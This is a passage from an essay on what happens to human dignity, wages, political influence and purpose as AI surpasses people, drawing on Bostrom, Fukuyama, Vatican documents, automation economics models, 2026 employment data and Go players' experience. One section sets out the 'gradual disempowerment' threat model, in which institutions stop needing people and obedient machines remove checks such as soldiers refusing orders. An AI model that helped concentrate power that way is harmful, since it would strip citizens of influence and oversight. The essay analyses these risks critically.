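Successionists also have to consider that the successors might feel nothing. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a future full of technological wonders but without conscious beings would be like a Disneyland without children. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *AI and Consciousness* (2025) that developers will soon build systems that are conscious according to some leading theories but not others, and that nobody will know which theories are right. Replacing humans would then risk ending all the experience known to exist for the sake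 of machines that might have none. Handing over control might also be irreversible, while waiting would let people decide once they knew more.

Happier machines would have no right to push people aside, just as children who expect to outlive their parents have no right to hasten their parents' deaths. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, even though more people would survive. Killing or dispossessing billions of people to make room for happier machines would be a far larger violation of the same kind.

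A slow and voluntary succession would avoid this objection. If people freely chose to have fewer children over many centuries while machines carried on their work, no one's rights would have to be violated. But defenders of such a succession would still have to show that the machines could enjoy or value what they inherited, and that people had a real choice.

### Merging and posthuman dignity

Kurzweil expects humans to merge with AI. Moravec described an extreme form of this, in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time. The patient notices no change and ends up with a mechanical body. Philosophers of personal identity have long disagreed about whether the patient in such a case survives or dies painlessly and is replaced by a good copy. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that more radical changes to a mind could destroy parts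 of human nature that people value.

If Buchanan is right about the threshold, people who merge with machines gain ability but not status, and those who decline don't lose any. If status instead rises with intelligence, merging helps only the people who do it, and they and the machines would both outrank everyone else.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights depend on a shared human essence, which he called "Factor X". It is what remains when one sets aside a person's looks, class, talents and other accidental traits. He thought it came from the whole combination of qualities such as reason, feeling and moral choice, not from any one of them alone. He worried that people who altered this combination might claim greater rights than those left behind. In 2004 he wrote that equality might be the first victim of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human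 limits with technology.

Bostrom replied in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that human and posthuman dignity are compatible. He distinguished dignity as moral status from dignity as a kind of excellence. Enhanced people might have more of this excellence but could still share the same basic moral status as everyone else. Modern societies already give equal legal rights to people of very different abilities, and over time they have extended those rights to people they once excluded. He saw no reason they could not include posthumans as well.

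Bostrom argues persuasively that enhancement need not take away anybody's dignity, but his response to Fukuyama's fear that the enhanced would stop respecting it is weaker. Existing differences in ability are small compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence, and people who won equal rights in the past could often strike, vote or fight for them. In later work with Shulman, Bostrom is more worried about what happens when some minds have far stronger claims than others.

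### Dignity as a gift

Catholic writers reach a similar conclusion about human equality from a different starting point. According to the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, people have dignity because God created them in his image, and it does not depend on skills, achievements or success. An unborn child, an unconscious person and a suffering old person therefore have as much dignity as anyone else. *Antiqua et Nova* also warns that treating human and machine intelligence as nearly the same could lead people to value one another only for the work they can do.

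In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, calls dignity a free gift that comes before anything a person does. It distinguishes transhumanists, who want to improve human beings and ultimately escape death, from posthumanists, who question whether there is a distinct human form worth preserving. It calls the transhumanist hope of immortality naive and arrogant, and accuses posthumanists of devaluing human beings. It defends a "situated anthropocentrism", in which humans have a unique and central value but cannot live without other creatures.

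Pope Leo XIV addressed this question in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) quotes his statement that dignity does not depend on a person's "abilities, wealth or position in life", or on whether they have made good choices. Cardinal Fernandez (2026), presenting the document, stressed its conclusion that humanity "must not be replaced or surpassed".

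The pope also wrote that AI systems have no experiences and "do not feel joy or pain", according to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*. He acknowledged that they often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity. The claim about human dignity does not depend on his view of what machines feel. If a future machine turned out to be conscious, people would have as much dignity as before, but those who had treated the machine as a mere tool might have seriously harmed it.

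The main weakness of this account is that its foundation will persuade few people who do not believe in God, though they may accept equal dignity on other grounds. *Antiqua et Nova* itself points to human rights as common ground. The Quran teaches that God honoured the children of Adam, which also makes human dignity a gift. Buddhists, by contrast, traditionally extend compassion to all sentient beings, so a machine that could suffer would deserve compassion alongside humans and animals, regardless of which was most intelligent.

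## Work, influence and purpose when machines do more

A person's moral worth does not depend on the market value of their work, their influence over institutions or their sense of purpose. If machines surpassed people, people could therefore lose any of these without mattering any less. They could also lose one without losing the others. Many retired people, for example, no longer earn wages but still vote and have a sense of purpose.

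### Workers and horses

In a 1983 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. He wrote that tractors, cars and trucks had made horses unnecessary, and that a farmer could not have put off the change by feeding his horses fewer oats. Leontief thought computers would make human labour less necessary in the same way. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and only three million horses in 1960.

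Horses had survived earlier inventions. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one by 1833, after the railway opened. But railways also created local work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses became obsolete only when engines could do almost all of their work.

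When Leontief was writing, American unemployment was above 10%, and he believed it was rising from one business cycle to the next. It has since fallen to 5.5% or lower several times. This counts against his forecast but not against the comparison, because the computers of the 1980s took over some tasks and created others, and so resembled railways more than tractors.

### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

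Many economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work where their disadvantage is smallest. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, gives an example. In an hour, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn at something she does less well. It therefore makes sense to employ her as a doctor even though the AI is five times better at the job.

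The example depends on computing being scarce. Suppose companies build so much of it that another unit rents for $20 an hour. If five human appointments do as much good as one with the AI, nobody will pay the human doctor more than $4 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage, and each appointment still saves a little computing, but she can't live on that wage if food and rent cost more.

Horses had the same problem. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plough one acre a day or move five ton-miles of goods, and a tractor that can plough five acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to move ten ton-miles of goods. But if the profit on those ten ton-miles is less than the cost of a day's keep for the horse, the farmer does better without it.

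Smith answers that a richer society would keep finding valuable new uses for AI, so computing would never become cheap enough to destroy human wages. That is possible, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it. In a later note, he stresses that his argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as a shortage of chips or restrictions on land and energy for data centres. Without such a limit, AI could outbid people for the land and energy they need to live.

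Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar point more pessimistically, guessing that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century. He argues that wages can fall if the supply of labour grows faster than the supply of the other things workers need, such as machines, buildings and land. If labour earns 60% of income in the standard production function he uses, and AI multiplies the supply of labour a hundredfold while machines and buildings stay the same, wages fall by about 84%. If machines and buildings also grow a hundredfold, and only land, which earns a tenth of income, stays fixed, wages fall by about 37%.

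A 58% improvement in technology would cancel the second fall. So Barnett's argument applies better to the distant future, when he expects innovation to approach physical limits, than to the next few decades. He also stresses that low wages need not mean poverty, because people could live on dividends, government support or charity.

### How wages could collapse before full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into small, unchanging tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, so extra output from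 one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

Automation has two opposite effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. But it also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, which lowers wages. Investment in new machines raises wages because it makes people scarcer relative to machines. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment.

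Their simulations start with machines able to do 61% of tasks. If the stock of machines never grew, wages would fall to a low of about 36% of their starting level once machines could do 82% of tasks. Nearly a fifth of tasks would still need people, but so many people would be available that an extra worker would be worth no more than an extra machine.

In the four main scenarios, the stock of machines does grow.

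| Scenario | Automation | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output growth of 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
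| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

After wages collapse in the baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18% a year. The model has a single household that owns all the machines, so that household becomes very rich despite its lower wages. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and someone with no savings would see only the fall in wages.

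The results also depend on which resources are scarce. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. On the other hand, Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even after full automation became technically possible if societies reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges.

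### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that in the long run computers will be able to do all valuable work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are plausible bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and live performance may be supplementary.

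Computers eventually take over all bottleneck work, meaning work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, though some people may still do it alongside them. If only people did such work, its supply would stay fixed and the shortage would hold back the rest of the economy. Comparative advantage can therefore keep a job exclusively human only if the economy can grow without more of it.

An hour of human work then earns at most the value of the computing needed to replace it. Wages stay above zero because computing is never free, but they stop rising with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Even at the higher figure, eight billion brains would together perform about 8 × 10^27 operations a second. If the world's computers reached 10^30 operations a second, labour would receive less than 1% of total income.

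Restrepo also proves that, if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages are higher than before AGI, because workers could otherwise form a separate economy without AI and earn as much as before. This conflicts less with Korinek and Suh's result than it seems to. In their model, workers start out with plenty of machines, which make them productive. When the machines become more useful elsewhere, workers lose that advantage, and their wages fall to what they would have earned with no machines.

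*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions by making physical work harder to automate than mental work. Labour then keeps a positive share of income however much computing grows. This could protect plumbers more than programmers, but only while capable robots stay expensive.

### What employment data show so far

No country has anything like full automation, and evidence from 2026 shows only small effects on total employment. The clearest warning sign concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. More experienced workers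 had no comparable gap.

The cause is disputed. A paper from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2026) calls the AI explanation flawed. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI doesn't by itself show which of these causes produced it. But the gap has kept widening long after rates rose, which makes AI a more plausible part of the explanation. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October the Yale Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment.

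Counts of layoffs are even harder to interpret. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that companies had blamed AI for 208,000 American job losses since May 2023. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 193,226 announced cuts over a similar period. Both figures rely on the reasons employers give, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales. They also omit people companies never hired.

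That omission may be large. Economists at Anthropic interviewed staff at 58 American companies that use its products. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that only two had eliminated a job entirely because of automation, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut contractors. The companies were not a random sample, so the proportions may be very different elsewhere.

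A broader survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covered more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Among companies using AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff. Among companies not using AI, 12% had cut staff. Only 9% of the AI users that cut staff, or about 1% of all AI users, said AI was a major reason. These figures don't show that AI created jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to adopt it.

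People who lose jobs exposed to AI seem to have more trouble finding new ones. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis of more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Since 2025, those from exposed jobs had taken about a month longer to find work and were about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The official survey behind the analysis doesn't record whether AI caused a job loss, so Goldman had to infer it from the occupation, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had eliminated the position.

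These figures don't test the models of full automation, in which wages may rise until shortly before they collapse, but they help show who is likely to have trouble first. In the "extreme" scenario for 2030 in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, total output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, while wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and higher in other occupations.

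### Why institutions might stop needing people

Leontief saw a limit to his comparison of workers with horses. Getting rid of horses caused no political problem, he wrote, "since horses don't vote", but people can vote and demand a share of what machines produce. The argument for gradual disempowerment is that this political protection may weaken once institutions no longer depend on human work.

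*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024, so a government that let its workforce become poor or rebellious would soon run short of money. Cultures depend on people to create and pass on stories, customs and beliefs. If AI could fill all these roles, institutions could neglect people without failing.

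Losses in each sphere could then cause losses in the others, even if nobody intends this and no AI rebels. Suppose AI companies become a government's main source of tax revenue. They gain influence over its laws and use that influence to obtain more land and energy for data centres. AI systems write most of the news and advise most voters, who come to see the changes as normal or inevitable. Poorer citizens have less money to organise against the changes.

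Oil-rich states offer partial evidence. Several Gulf monarchies get most of their revenue from oil rather than taxes, and give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state doesn't depend much on its citizens' taxes, although the Norwegian state still needs citizens to staff it.

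### Owners, voters and AI delegates

People might keep their influence by owning the machines. Leontief gave the example of a prosperous Iowa farm family that, over fifty years, had come to work less but earn more because it owned the equipment that replaced its labour. Conversable Economist points out that he omitted the fall in the share of American workers in farming, from 25–30% to 2–3% over the same period, which meant that most of the family's neighbours had left farming altogether.

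A government could give everyone shares in AI companies, or pay a basic income from taxes on computing. Restrepo discusses both kinds of policy. They are the best answer to falling wages but a weaker answer to lost influence, because shares have value only if courts and police enforce the owners' rights. If the state no longer needed its citizens, they would have to rely on its continued willingness to protect their property.

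A second objection is that voting doesn't depend on work. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut their benefits. This is some evidence that people can have power without being economically useful.

Pensioners don't work, but they live in states that still depend on other people's work, and many have children who would defend them. In a fully automated economy, nearly everyone would be without work, as pensioners are now, and states would depend on the work of very few people.

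Governments also need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed partly because troops refused to attack the Russian parliament. Machines built to obey would remove that safeguard, and those who controlled them might be able to ignore an election result. There is still good reason to expect people in established democracies to lose influence slowly, because voters could act while officials and soldiers were still human.

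People might also have AI systems that act for them, reading proposed laws, negotiating contracts and warning them when a policy would harm their interests. An ordinary citizen could then have better advice than a minister has today. The systems would have to serve their users' interests rather than those of the companies that run them. Rich users' systems might also have far more computing power than poor users' systems. When systems compete, one that stops to explain each decision to its user may lose to one that doesn't, so people could end up approving decisions they no longer understand.

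*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment could cause strikes, bans or a fall in investment long before people lost their influence. This makes a steady loss of influence less likely, but an interruption helps only if people use it to change who controls the technology. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing disempowerment would take substantial regulation and international coordination.

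### Go and chess after the machines won

Even people with secure incomes and real political power might miss being needed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that work also provides a timetable, an identity, friends and status. Go and chess players already live with machines that are better than they are at their life's work.

The South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost four of five games to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the top player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a dispute with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost to a stronger version in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that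 "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Other players learned from the machines. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study in *PNAS* of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. They also recorded when each game first departed from every earlier game in the data. Decisions had improved little for decades, then became markedly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves were more strongly associated with good play than before.

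Timing alone cannot show that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues in which Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The article also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

The new moves may be less original than they look, since a move can be new to human play and still come from a machine. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017. Players may understand the game better as a result, but they are partly learning from a program they will never surpass.

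Go and chess remained popular after machines beat their best players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* calls the programs a boon to Go, because Lee Sedol's defeat brought publicity and players gained excellent teaching tools. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov.

Games are an unusually favourable case, however, because spectators want to see people compete and tournaments ban help from machines. A patient with cancer, by contrast, wants the best treatment, whoever or whatever provides it. Horses kept the jobs that require a horse, such as racing and pony rides, but those jobs employed far fewer horses. Go and chess show that people can enjoy getting better at something a machine does best, but not that such activities could pay most people's wages or replace the satisfaction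 of being needed.

### Purpose without necessary work

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought games were what would remain once people had everything they needed. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because golf couldn't exist without them. In Suits's utopia, machines provide every good and have solved every scientific problem. Someone who builds a house by hand there is playing a game, since they could have a house without building it.

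Suits himself acknowledged the difficulty through his character the Grasshopper, who imagines people deciding that life isn't worth living if it is only a game. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that solved problems still need solving. Someone who values medicine because it saves lives may not be satisfied by a medical puzzle that a machine has already solved.

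In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher says he thinks paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, and he welcomes its end. He is more worried about machines taking over science, moral choices and other activities that let people shape the world. He considers whether people should respond by merging with technology to stay useful or by devoting themselves to games and other pursuits whose results matter little outside them. He prefers the second, partly because merging could preserve the competitive pressures that make work unpleasant.

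Critics of such a life often compare it with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its users the illusion of success. Danaher can reply that a player's skill, friendships and victories are real even if the setting is artificial. That answers the complaint that the victories are illusory, but not the complaint that they are unimportant. The second complaint is more serious for some people than for others. Many already care more about their families, music or sport than about their contribution to the economy, but others would badly miss making that contribution.

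Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), distinguishing a world in which nobody needs to work from one in which almost no effort has a practical point. In the second, a drug could keep people fitter than exercise, and a robot might bring up children better than their parents. Much of today's leisure would also lose part of its purpose. He suggests that people could still enjoy pleasure, beauty and activities done for their own sake. They could also have purposes that depend on other people, such as writing a song for a friend who wants one written by them rather than by a machine.

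He also considers giving people artificial purposes, for example by altering their minds to care intensely about a goal. This could make life feel meaningful, but as with the machine given the wish for fourteen stars, a desire that somebody installed because it was easy to satisfy seems a poor replacement for a reason to act. Purposes that depend on friendship or tradition are more convincing, because they already matter to people who have no need to work.

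Evidence from unemployment is a poor guide to these imagined worlds. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. People had far more free time, but library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, and many men lost track of how they spent their days. However, the villagers were also poor and had lost their jobs involuntarily. Surveys of workers are also hard to interpret. According to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*, 16% of workers in the OECD survey were very or extremely worried about losing their jobs to AI within a year, and another 40% had some concern. Those workers could have feared losing their income, their purpose or both.

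### Which losses need a singularity?

Wages can fall without an intelligence explosion. AI has to be capable and cheap enough to replace people at most paid tasks, but it doesn't have to improve itself or become more intelligent than they are. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero without an explosion. Young workers could have trouble finding jobs well before that, because employers only need to automate the simpler tasks that beginners usually do.

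Gradual disempowerment also requires only AI that can replace people, including officials and soldiers, in the roles that give them leverage. An intelligence explosion would make it more dangerous by leaving less time to respond. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, a government has about three years before wages collapse if full automation takes five years, and most of two decades if it takes 20.

A sense of purpose can be lost even more easily. Lee Sedol lost much of his because of a program that could only play Go. Bostrom's deeper problem, in which almost no human effort has a practical point, requires technology far beyond anything that exists, and developing it would probably take superintelligence. But that technology could just as well arrive over centuries as in a sudden explosion.
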